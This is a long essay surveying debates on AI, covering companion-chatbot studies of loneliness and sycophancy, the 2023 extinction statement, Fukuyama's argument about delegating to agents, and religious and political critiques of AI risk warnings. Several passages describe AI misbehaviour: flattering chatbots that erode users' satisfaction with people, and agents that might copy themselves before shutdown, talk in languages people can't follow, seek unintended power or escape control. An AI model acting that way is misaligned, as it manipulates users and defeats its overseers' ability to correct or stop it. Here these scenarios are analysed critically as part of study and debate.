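Christopher DiCarlo, a philosopher who works on the risks of AI, was a guest on the same programme. He worries that companies will let their systems keep improving themselves past the human level, and that nobody knows what such a system would think of us. In the 1990s he tried to raise money to build a giant reasoning machine. He wanted it "boxed", with no connection to the outside world, so that people could contain it if it became superintelligent. Hunt cited Alan Turing's 1948 suggestion that people might train intelligent machines much as they bring up children, and said that we might find a way forward if we could "cherish and love our creations".

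Good care works on children largely because of the dispositions they bring to it. A baby is born ready to attach itself to whoever feeds it, and it soon minds when they are cross. Engineers don't know how to give a machine such dispositions and be sure they will last, so telling them to raise it well mostly restates the problem they are already working on. Parents are also far stronger than their child for years, and the child ends up only about as strong as they are. Even so, some people from loving homes turn out cruel. Everyone else survives this because no single person is much more powerful than the rest of us combined, but we would not have that protection against a superintelligence.

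Neglect could still make matters worse. A company that releases a system and takes no interest in how it behaves is doing what Victor did, and Hunt is right to call that a moral failure as well as a technical one. But her advice conflicts with DiCarlo's. Solitude ruined Shelley's creature, so if a machine really is like a child, shutting it in a box is a terrible way to raise it. The box harms nobody if the machine is not like a child, but then the comparison with parents gives us much less guidance.

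Whether makers can care for what they create also depends on who funds them. In the novel Victor works alone, so he needs only a change of heart to care for his creature. In del Toro's version, an arms profiteer pays for the research because he wants to live for ever. An engineer today who wants to spend another year looking after a system has to persuade investors whose money could go to a rival. DiCarlo said on the programme that the pursuit of money and military power works against restraint. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson added that machines built to imitate people tend to concentrate wealth and weaken workers. A list of duties does not explain how anyone would get them honoured in such a market, where most people affected by AI have no share in the companies that make it.

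The history of child labour partly supports Hunt on this point. In Shelley's lifetime, British mill owners, who also faced competition, employed small children for very long hours. Parliament began to limit this effectively in 1833, although the children and most of their parents could not vote. So people can win protection for those who have no power in a market. But it took decades of campaigning, and the campaigners could point to children whose suffering nobody seriously doubted.

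### Companions that ask for nothing

Hunt mostly asks whether people can love artificial beings. Critics of companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as friends or lovers, start from the fact that some people already say they do. These critics worry about the effect on everyone else.

1. Friends and lovers are vulnerable to each other. Either may refuse, leave, fall ill or die, and each needs things that the other would sometimes rather not give.
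2. This is a large part of why their love is worth having. A friend who listens at midnight could have gone to bed.
3. People learn patience and forgiveness by meeting such demands.
4. A chatbot makes none. It doesn't tire and needs no comfort, and it has no life of its own that might take it elsewhere.
5. People who get used to this will find one another more trouble than they are worth.

*We Are All Victor Frankenstein*, an essay in VoegelinView, blames the wish behind the product. Its author thinks people want to escape the awkwardness of meeting strangers, the fear of rejection and the long work of forgiving, and sees this as the same impatience with reality that ruined Victor. One of the essay's examples is the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with an operating system that will never die and can talk to others while it talks to him, so his time means little to it. Another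 is an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a widow buys a copy of her dead partner and finds that he won't fight with her properly because he has no will of his own.

Sandel's idea that parents learn from children they did not choose also applies to AI companions. Someone who can rewrite a companion's personality on a settings page doesn't have to accept it as it is.

The philosopher John Danaher defended friendship with machines in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He begins with Aristotle, who distinguished friends who are useful to each other, friends who enjoy each other's company, and friends who admire each other's character and wish each other well. Most people will allow that a robot could be useful or amusing. Danaher argues that it could also be a friend in the highest sense, which is usually taken to need four things:

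- The friends care about each other.
- They are honest about who they are.
- They stand on a roughly equal footing.
- They share many sides of life.

Danaher says we judge whether a human friend cares by what she says and does over time, because we can't observe her feelings directly. If a robot consistently behaved in the same way, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. He says human friendships have equality and a shared life only to some degree, and later robots might have more of both than today's robots do. He adds that robots that fell short of friendship could still improve human friendships by taking over some of the work that people now expect of their friends.

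Danaher's point about evidence is hard to dismiss, but our evidence about friends includes more than their behaviour towards us. We know that they are creatures like ourselves, and that being kind requires them to give something up. We also know that a companion chatbot is kind because a company trained it to please, and that the company earns more when its customers stay. A man who learned that an agency had been paying his best friend by the hour would want to reconsider the friendship, even if the friend had behaved perfectly. Evolution also shaped human kindness for purposes that were not very noble, as Danaher could reply, but evolution does not make money from our friendships.

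He was also defending a claim about what robots could become, so saying that today's chatbots are or are not true friends does not refute him.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Many people already use AI socially. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice.

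The best evidence that chatbots comfort people comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In April 2023, the researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in one of several ways and measured how lonely they felt before and after. Some talked to a chatbot that the researchers had presented as human.

| Fifteen minutes spent | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
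|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as the person did. It helped more than people had expected, so some lonely people may be passing up something that would comfort them. The groups were small because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the results held when they put most of them back. The large drop among people who believed they were talking to a human is hard to interpret, because only 37% of that group believed it, and people who are easy to fool may differ from the rest in other ways.

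The "person" in the experiment was a stranger from the same website, so the chatbot matched fifteen minutes of texting with a stranger, which is far less than matching a friend. De Freitas and colleagues also ran a study in which people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. They too felt less lonely, but loneliness also fell in the comparison group, so the chatbot can't explain all of the change. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how the chatbot behaved. Whether people felt heard mattered most, more than how competently the chatbot kept up the conversation.

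### Four weeks, and the trouble with heavy users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI that followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an expressive one, and to have conversations about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything at all.

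Journalists and critics often cite the trial for its finding about heavy use. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial loneliness. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent with it, so this finding doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes. Someone whose marriage breaks up in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and use the chatbot more because of the breakup.

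The conditions the researchers did assign made little difference. After adjusting for time spent, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed. People who discussed personal matters were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but also less dependent on the chatbot. The voices led people to talk for longer, however, so adjusting for time removes part of their effect.

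Across the whole group, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show whether chatbots affected either one. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

Gallup's survey has the same gap. Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Some of their other findings suggest that the idea of a generation lost to chatbots is exaggerated. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Most of those with AI companions gave the relationship a middling rating, though Gault reports large differences between countries. Nearly half of the Australians with a companion rated the relationship highly, compared with only 12% of the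 Poles. Young people with no friendships of any kind stood out most for lacking a trusted adult outside the family, an old problem that has little to do with software.

Following people for longer gives somewhat better evidence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, then surveyed them again about a year later. Those who were still deeply involved with their companions had lower well-being, and spending less time with people face to face accounted for most of the link. The critics would predict this result, but it could also arise if people whose friends had moved away turned to chatbots for company. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and the researchers measured chatbot use and time with others at the same point, so they could not tell which had changed first.

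One death has probably shaped public opinion more than all these surveys. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, fell in love with a Character.AI companion, withdrew from his family and friends and took his own life. The essayist in VoegelinView quotes him as writing that he felt "more connected" with her and happier in his room. His death is a reason for companies to take great care with children, but one case doesn't show how common such deaths are or what would have happened to him without the companion.

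### Do people turn away from one another?

Three later experiments come closer to testing whether undemanding company from AI makes human company harder to tolerate. In each, the researchers randomly assigned participants to different conditions, so the results are stronger evidence about causes.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it act more or less eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in the bond. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday. People found the warm versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Meanwhile, they grew more attached. They were sadder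 when conversations ended than people with the cold versions, and keener to have an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was neither better nor worse. About 23% of all the participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, comes closest to the last step of the critics' argument. After one conversation about a personal problem with a sycophantic AI, which keeps agreeing with its user, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them than people who had talked to a neutral AI did. A longer experiment divided 1,364 people among a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that argued with them, and no AI. After three weeks, those with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their interactions with other people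 at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. They did not spend less time with others.

The difference is small, but it is in the direction the critics feared, and it came from flattery, since both groups had been talking to a machine. The trouble may therefore lie less in confiding in a program than in confiding in one that never suggests the user might be at fault. A company could change that, but it might not want to. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, chiefly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

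In an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. The effect was small but was still present two weeks after they could use AI again. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their general mood did not improve.

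About 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often to get things done, although about four in five had used AI socially at some time. Some explained afterwards that they had gone back to asking people for help, such as a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. If that explains the result, machines can reduce human contact without anyone loving them, simply because they are the quickest source of practical help. This fits neither side of the dispute very well. The critics focused on people who love machines, but practical use may have the larger effect.

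The experiment has weaknesses. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who had just earned $80 for giving up AI may have been inclined to report that it did them good. The one-day group also had more dropouts. But Zhao and colleagues had a comparison group, and they studied people who already used AI in their daily lives.

### What a loneliness score leaves out

De Freitas and colleagues define loneliness, much as other researchers do, as a gap between the connection people have and the connection they want. A person can close that gap by finding a friend or by ceasing to want one. If a woman came to feel that a chatbot was all the company she needed, she would score as less lonely, and the critics would say this was exactly what they had feared.

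The researchers also questioned only the users, not their partners. A man who tells his worries to a chatbot on the train may come home calmer and kinder, or he may stop confiding in his wife. She might notice after a year, but a survey of him could easily miss the difference. Counting the hours that people spend together doesn't settle it either, since couples can spend time together and still be indifferent to each other.

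Love partly consists of what people will do for someone else, such as sitting up with a sick friend or forgiving a brother who hasn't quite apologised. Questionnaires about support and satisfaction mostly measure what people receive, so they hardly capture Hunt's idea of love, which a person gives without being sure of the other mind. They also don't help assess Danaher's claim, because people can feel thoroughly understood by something that has no understanding.

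After his mother died of cancer, the writer Cody Delistraty gave transcripts of interviews he had recorded with her to Project December, a service that imitates the dead. He told the chatbot things he wished he had told her, and asked her to forgive him. The essayist in VoegelinView sees this as a refusal to accept loss, which seems harsh, since people have always talked to the dead at their graves. But only his mother could have given the forgiveness he asked for, even if a psychologist had found that he felt better afterwards.

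## Political and legal theorists on the extinction warnings since 2023

The heads of the largest AI companies have said publicly that a future AI system might wipe out humanity. On 30 May 2023, they joined many scientists and other public figures in signing a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did a former president of Estonia and a number of philosophers, legal scholars and political scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign.

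The statement is deliberately only one sentence long. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement should open up discussion. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand or one in two. It gives no cause, date or remedy, and it doesn't commit anyone to stop building anything. The only outcome it mentions is human extinction, so it doesn't cover a future in which people survive under the direction of machines.

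Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should now make the same effort over AI. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because governments owned the bombs and no company depended on selling them widely. AI companies earn more when more people use their systems, so they would lose sales by holding back.

### Fukuyama on delegating too much

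In 2002 Francis Fukuyama considered machines that kill their makers one of the easier threats. He changed his mind in *Delegation and Destruction*, an essay for the online magazine Persuasion, which RealClearBooks (2025) listed on 16 June. That summer he told Yascha Mounk, in *Francis Fukuyama on War in the Middle East*, that he had never understood the fear of extinction because it seemed to him that somebody could always hit a kill switch. He now saw a way the switch might fail, drawing on his own subject, the study of how governments and other large organisations work.

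1. Every organisation has to delegate. Subordinates often know more than their superiors and can act faster, so a boss who tries to decide everything will fail.
2. Delegating means losing some control. The essay puts it as a trade-off: "There is no way of maximizing both agent autonomy and central control".
3. AI agents, systems that make decisions a person would otherwise make, will come to know far more than any subordinate. The reasons for delegating to them will therefore keep getting stronger.
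4. Engineers grow these systems and do not write out their behaviour, so nobody knows whether an agent deserves the trust that people place in it.
5. Agents might talk to one another in a language that people can't follow, or copy themselves onto other computers before anyone tries to switch them off.
6. China and the United States are racing, as are the companies. Whoever limits delegation slows down, so few will.

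Fukuyama guessed in his interview with Walker that people would one day give machines power over life and death. By the time he spoke to Mounk, he believed they had done so with Russian and Ukrainian drones that recognise and destroy targets without human approval.

Fukuyama had denied that machines have Factor X, and with it human dignity, largely because he thought they would feel nothing. Those doubts do not affect this argument, because an agent can hold authority without feeling anything. A gradual transfer of authority is also more believable than a sudden revolt, because each step looks like ordinary good management. Butler's scholar described much the same process in *Erewhon*.

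Fukuyama's argument establishes only a loss of control, though, which falls well short of extinction. Governments often lose control of their contractors, and the usual result is a project that finishes late and over budget. To reach extinction, he has to rely on the claim, taken from arguments about misalignment, that AI systems would pursue their own goals at people's expense. He also exaggerates when he says that nobody controls how the systems develop. Engineers choose what a system learns from and what they reward, even if the result surprises them.

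His comparison with human subordinates could count either against trusting AI or in favour of it. A minister can trust a civil servant partly because the civil servant has a pension to lose, has colleagues who might report her, and can only be in one office at a time. Thousands of copies of one model share whatever fault it has, so setting one copy to watch another may achieve little. But engineers can test a model in ten thousand imaginary crises before deploying it, which no minister can do with a candidate. They will learn a lot from those tests if the model behaves the same way in a real crisis.

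Readers of Persuasion objected in the comments under the essay. One, who signed himself Jerry Kaplan, called it "a wild exaggeration" to say that AI's existential threat is real. He wrote that AI systems don't want anything and that the danger comes from people who misuse them. He added that agents were "pretty much nowhere yet" and that only a fool would let one sign contracts. His claim about the state of agents is out of date, now that companies give them software tasks lasting a day or more. His point that AI systems don't want anything doesn't refute the essay's argument, because an agent that wants nothing can still do great damage if it has authority that nobody can take back. Kaplan was right that most people would read more into the word "existential" than the essay had shown.

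Another reader proposed giving each person an AI agent that owes loyalty to its user, as a trustee does to a beneficiary, and having independent auditors check it. That would deal with agents that secretly serve the company that sold them. It would help less with Fukuyama's fourth step, because auditors can't certify that a system is trustworthy if they have no way to tell.

Fukuyama pays little attention to how delegation might help citizens. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) consider how agents might both worsen and relieve the pressures on liberal democracies. A rule that simply limited delegation would stop an agent that helped a tenant appeal against an eviction as well as one that sent the same housing office ten thousand invented complaints.

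### Rathore and Žižek on a morality nobody can read

The title of *Will AI Murder Us All?* (2026), by the Indian philosopher Aakash Singh Rathore, refers to the fear of extinction, but much of the book's argument concerns morality. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek discusses the book in an essay of the same title in New Polity, a Catholic magazine. Žižek begins with the puzzle of why nobody has detected other civilisations in a universe so old and large. One answer is that the technology a civilisation needs to reach the stars also lets it destroy itself, and sooner or later somebody uses it that way. Rathore asks how humanity could be an exception.

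Rathore gives two reasons for doubting that a superintelligence would improve on human morality in a way anyone could welcome. Some enthusiasts hope it would, and they have in mind something like Friedrich Nietzsche's overman, who makes his own values instead of inheriting them.

Rathore argues that a superior system might reason about suffering or fairness in a way that made perfect sense to it and none to us. If such a system cut off one valley while sharing out water in a drought, it might give the farmers there a reason about the distant future that no philosopher or hydrologist could follow. The system may be right, but the farmers can't tell a profound moral insight from a mistake or a favour to the system's owner, so they can neither agree with the decision nor properly blame anyone for it. Rathore calls this "total moral opacity", and his end-of-morality argument applies even if the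 system is good.

People already obey experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who knows no oncology accepts chemotherapy, but she can ask whether the doctor's other patients lived, and she and the doctor agree that living is the goal. The farmers have no such test, because they can't understand what counts as a fair result. I think this is the best part of Rathore's case, and it supports the fairly modest conclusion that people should not hand over decisions of this kind to a system whose reasons they can't examine, however wise it may be. It doesn't show that a system trained on human writing will have an alien ethics. Today's chatbots give reasons for their answers in familiar moral language, though those reasons may not describe how the system reached its answer.

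His other reason is nearly the opposite. AI may "harden our tendencies toward conformity and herd behaviour", and the technology billionaires may be building a world of "banal corporate androids", which Nietzsche would have hated. The trouble here is that the machines are too familiar and repeat people's most common opinions back to them. Both reasons can be sound if they apply at different times, with conformity first and opacity later. Conformity is much easier to investigate. Researchers could ask several hundred people to judge the same moral dilemmas, some with the help of one popular assistant and some without, and compare how similar the answers were within each group.

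According to Žižek, Rathore blames the economic system more than the technology. People know that they would all do better by cooperating, but capitalism teaches them to distrust one another, and even to accept a loss as long as a rival loses more. That attitude would seriously undermine the peace that Salib and Goldstein hope to secure through trade between people and machines. In their game, both sides gain equally from trade. If each side cares only about being ahead of the other, equal gains have no value to either, while a successful attack still gives the attacker an advantage, so peace would not become the better choice however long they traded.

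Žižek doubts that abolishing capitalism would cure this. He thinks envy is part of human desire itself, and he finds it even in movements for equality, whose members will often accept suffering only if everyone else suffers too.

Žižek also questions Rathore's sympathy for the cyborg, which Donna Haraway made famous in a manifesto four decades ago. Haraway saw people as already mixed with their machines, and hoped they could turn technologies developed for war and profit against the systems that produced them. Žižek can't see how the human part of such a mixture would teach the machine part to care. A human mind has a body that can be hurt. It hesitates, and it lives among other people whom it never fully understands. An AI agent, he says, does its job "without compassion or pain", and he thinks it differs in kind from a human mind.

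That may be true of the agent and still prove less than he wants. A hospital rota feels no compassion, but people have drawn up rotas so that somebody sits with dying patients at four in the morning. People have always built care into things that don't care, such as laws and pension funds. But they have to keep checking them, because a rota doesn't notice when it has stopped serving its purpose.

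Rathore would begin, as the Buddha did, with the suffering and humiliation that people can see around them, rather than offer a new set of universal values. He would then ask what part AI and the legacy of colonialism play in them. A regulator would find little here to implement, but it would at least change whom she consulted first.

### Leo XIV on becoming more than human

Žižek was writing for a Catholic magazine, and two popes have made AI a subject for Catholic political thought. Leo XIV chose his name partly in memory of Leo XIII, whose letter *Rerum Novarum* took the side of factory workers in 1891. On the anniversary of that letter, Leo XIV (2026) addressed the *res novae*, or new things, "of our time", as the introduction calls them, in *Magnifica Humanitas*. It is an encyclical, a letter of papal teaching for the whole Church. In its opening sentence, Leo says humanity faces a choice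 between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city. In the Book of Genesis, the people of Babel try to build a tower to heaven and end up unable to understand one another.

The encyclical discusses the human person before it turns to machines. It describes the human being as the image of a God who is three persons in one, which in Catholic teaching means that people are made for relationships and become themselves by giving and receiving love. Equal dignity and human rights follow from this and do not depend on a person's abilities. Leo therefore avoids the difficulty that people with severe dementia posed for Fukuyama. But his argument rests on a religious premise that many citizens reject, though plenty of them accept the conclusion on other grounds.

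Leo treats transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives underlying the promises of AI. He contrasts them with "the limit, the heart, the grandeur of the human person" and presents grace as the authentic way to become "more than human". Christian theologians have long taught that people are meant to share in God's own life, so a Catholic can't object to the wish itself to go beyond human nature. The objection is to the transhumanist's expectation of doing so by engineering, because grace is a gift that no one can manufacture. Limits matter in this tradition because people who fall ill, grow old and need help give others a reason to love them, and learn to accept being loved.

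Leo can name the giver missing from Sandel's argument about giftedness, but he faces the same old difficulty about medicine. If people learn to love through their limits, a doctor who removes a limit seems to take away a chance to learn. The Church runs thousands of hospitals, so it plainly doesn't think that illness should be left alone, and it must distinguish relieving people's limits from despising them. That distinction depends on attitude, and two patients could have the same implant for opposite reasons, so it is more useful for guiding a person's conscience than for writing a law.

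The last chapter contrasts a "culture of power" with a "civilization of love", an expression that Paul VI introduced in 1970. It discusses the normalisation of war, AI in weapons, the weakness of international institutions, and the need to take the point of view of victims. Love here concerns how nations and classes treat one another, and has little to do with the companions and chatbots that worry other critics. A section of an earlier chapter recalls Augustine's two cities, one built by love of self and the other by love of God. On this view, a society could avoid extinction and still be built on love of self, like Babel.

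*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, nonetheless says that the risk of human extinction deserves serious attention. It says that machines that can kill on their own are a small step from machines capable of destruction on a vast scale, and that some researchers therefore see a risk to humanity itself. The catastrophe it describes would come from weapons and war, much as in Fukuyama's example of the drones, and would not require a machine with strange goals.

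Catholic social teaching also has a rule about delegation, called subsidiarity, which *Magnifica Humanitas* restates: a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. Applied to AI, this rule would make Fukuyama's trade-off look different, because delegating a decision to a village council gives more people practice in governing themselves, while delegating it to a machine, even a local one, takes the decision away from everybody.

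### Who gains from the warning

Other theorists are suspicious of the warning itself. James O'Sullivan, who works on digital culture in Ireland, argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, that forecasts of superintelligence are also bids for authority. Critics of this kind reason roughly that a danger to the whole species is an emergency, that in an emergency people defer to those who understand the danger, and that the people who claim to understand this one best are building the machines. On this view, the builders' warning makes them more important and leads investors to think the product must be extraordinarily powerful. It also makes the harm AI already does, such as wrongful arrests or badly paid work labelling data, look trivial by comparison.

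This argument has some merit. Two weeks before the statement came out, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Licensing may well protect the public, but it also protects companies that can afford lawyers from competition by those that can't.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present effects or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe worried more about it, but they worried no less about present harms, which concerned people more to begin with. The experiments didn't cover legislators, whose time is limited,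 or the foundations that pay for research, so the warnings could still distract either group.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres take the suspicion further back, tracing the ambition to build a general artificial intelligence through transhumanism to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that those who promise paradise and those who warn of extinction share the same family of ideas. Either way, they say, a small group appoints itself to decide what the future of humanity should be. This history fits Rubin's extinctionists better than it fits the many signatories who came to the subject from computer security or the study of pandemics.

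### Old apocalypses and new ones

Long before the statement, Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had compared Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and similar writers with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. He made the comparison in a 2008 article and a book, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). The ancient writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world, and they expected God to replace it with a perfect one and give the faithful new, incorruptible bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in books about robotics, with evolution in the place of God and computers as the new bodies. He also thought that such promises served a worldly purpose by bringing robotics researchers prestige and money.

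In 2019 the anthropologist Beth Singler, who did fieldwork among transhumanists and people preoccupied with superintelligence, described both existential hope and existential despair among them. The 2023 statement warns of extinction without offering the hope of a heaven.

Scholars can make this comparison without thinking the forecasts false, and it couldn't show that they are. It can explain why a story about the end of the world grips people, and why some of them still believe it when dates pass and nothing happens. That is a good reason to ask a forecaster what would change his mind. But the statement differs in an important way from most apocalypses, in which God has fixed the end and human beings can only prepare for it. It calls for "mitigating" the risk, which would make no sense if the end were certain. It is closer to the story of Jonah, who tells the people of Nineveh that their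 city will fall in forty days. They repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious at having been made to look wrong. Anyone whose warning prevents a disaster may look wrong in the same way.

*Antiqua et Nova* makes the comparison with religion from a religious point of view. It warns against turning to AI as a substitute for God, and adds that people who did so would really be worshipping themselves. A believer can consistently hold this view and also think that AI might kill us.

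### A warning can be useful to someone and true

A warning can be correct even if the person giving it profits from it, just as fires are a real danger even though smoke alarm companies gain from people's fear of them. Knowing who profits helps us judge how far to rely on that person's word, which matters less when the warning comes with an argument we can assess. Carlsmith set out premises that any reader can dispute, so his motives hardly matter. The one-sentence statement contains no argument and persuades people through its signatories' names, so questions about their interests matter far more.

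Commercial interests are also harder to interpret than the critics suggest. Many critics think that Altman exaggerates the danger because he has something to sell. Fukuyama inferred the opposite from the same commercial interest when he told Mounk's listeners not to rely on Altman because he "wants to downplay the dangers". Fukuyama recommended Hinton instead, arguing that a man whose career is largely over has less reason to distort the truth.

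By 2026, people who wanted no regulation were using the accusation as a weapon. O'Sullivan, by contrast, wants more public control over AI companies. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of posts and articles claiming that those who warn about AI are running a paid campaign for left-wing causes or for OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that industry insiders and political groups were spreading this story for their own reasons, and that it had influenced politicians and the White House. He grants that well-funded groups do promote the warnings and also deserve scepticism.

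If everyone in the debate has an interest in the outcome, one response is to take the decision away from all of them. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist known for her work on citizens' assemblies, proposes this in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). She accepts that AI is becoming dangerously powerful and wants an assembly to slow it down, one that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of governments and AI companies. Arendt might have approved, since she thought such questions belonged to citizens.

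In an assembly of a thousand people that matched the world's population, roughly 180 would be Indian and about 40 American. Most of the people AI will affect would, for once, be represented. But several of the leading AI companies are American, and it is hard to imagine the US government obeying a body in which Americans had one vote in twenty-five. The assembly might still shame governments into acting, as campaigners against child labour did, and it could address O'Sullivan's complaint about who gets to define the danger.

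### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on the speed of institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan look for a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change.

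Kapoor and Narayanan had given the basis for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between making a product, a firm's decision to use it, and diffusion, the spread of its use through a society. Diffusion can require new habits, new laws and restructured firms, and they argue that it is slow wherever mistakes endanger people. For instance, a hospital that buys a diagnostic program still has to decide who is responsible for its errors, retrain staff and satisfy an insurer.

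Their disagreement with Fukuyama is empirical. He expects competition to push organisations into delegating more to AI than is safe, while they expect organisations to delegate slowly. There are examples of both, since armies at war have moved very fast and hospitals have not. The new essay adds a reason for delay, a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. A computer can verify a proof, for example, but nobody can quickly verify a foreign policy. A careful minister would then delegate only the first kind of task, though one in a hurry might not distinguish between the two.

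Hospitals' slowness to adopt AI offers little protection if the danger starts inside an AI company. AI companies use their own systems before anyone else does and don't have to wait for an insurer. A system that escaped control there would not have to spread through society first. The argument that organisations adopt AI slowly is therefore much stronger against a forecast of sudden mass unemployment than against a forecast of sudden takeover.

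Kapoor and colleagues want governments to reform institutions now, and they call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Spare transformers, paper records and staff who can work without computers would help a country recover from a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI launched it. No country could recover from human extinction, but an AI system would need electricity, money and obedient people to take power, so a country that guarded access to all three would be harder to take over.

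## How the arguments differ in assumptions, evidence and aims

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Fukuyama about how quickly organisations will hand decisions to machines, and the next ten years will probably show who was right. Habermas's disagreement with people who fear extinction is instead about what should worry us. Proof that no machine would ever hurt anyone would greatly relieve them, but it would not address his concern about healthy children whom nobody had hurt.

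The table sets five of the arguments side by side, including those of Jonas and Habermas, which later readers extended to AI.

| Argument | What people could lose | Must the AI act on its own? | What would count against it | What should be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Future generations, or their ability to choose for themselves | No, people's combined acts are enough | Evidence that the effects are small or that people can undo them | Governments should refuse any gamble with humanity as a whole |
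| Habermas | Their view of themselves as equals who lead their own lives | No, parents make the decision | Designed children who grow up feeling free and equal | Citizens should debate limits before the technology arrives |
| Brownsword | Chances to do right when they could do wrong | No, a lock will do | People who stay considerate after years without the chance to do harm | Regulators should reject uses that undermine survival, agency or moral agency |
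| Hunt | Care between makers and what they make | No, the neglect is human | Creations that turn dangerous however well people treat them | Makers should accept duties, and artificial creatures should have rights |
| Formal catastrophic-risk argument | Their lives, or most of humanity's future potential | Usually, by seeking power that nobody meant it to have | Evidence that very capable systems stay under control | Governments should spend in proportion to the expected loss, or halt development |

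The common objection that a program has no will of its own, even if true, applies only to some versions of the formal argument. It doesn't apply to the version in which people gradually lose influence to systems that do exactly what their owners ask. Nor does it apply to Brownsword's argument, which begins with locks, since locks have no will either.

Engineers can test, up to a point, whether a system stays under control. The evidence that would count against Habermas or Brownsword may take decades to gather. Part of Jonas's argument cannot be tested at all. In his 1972 talk, he expected most people to agree that a humanity worthy of the name ought always to exist, but he called this as "undemonstrable" as the claim that a world is better than no world. Evidence could show that a particular technology is harmless, and so not forbidden by the duty Jonas describes, but it could not show that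 people have no such duty.

### Three futures

In one imagined world a century from now, machines have killed everyone. In a second, people are healthy, rich and cheerful, but machines decide the laws, where people work and whom they marry, and nobody can take those decisions back. In a third, people govern themselves and live as they please, but they have stopped making moral judgements because devices prevent most wrongdoing and digital assistants settle whatever is left.

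All five arguments give grounds for calling extinction a catastrophe. Habermas would not need species ethics to say so, because killing people violates their rights. Brownsword says that using machine learning in weapons of mass destruction would clearly violate the conditions for existence. He also suggests that regulators need not take seriously the view that humanity has a moral duty to end itself.

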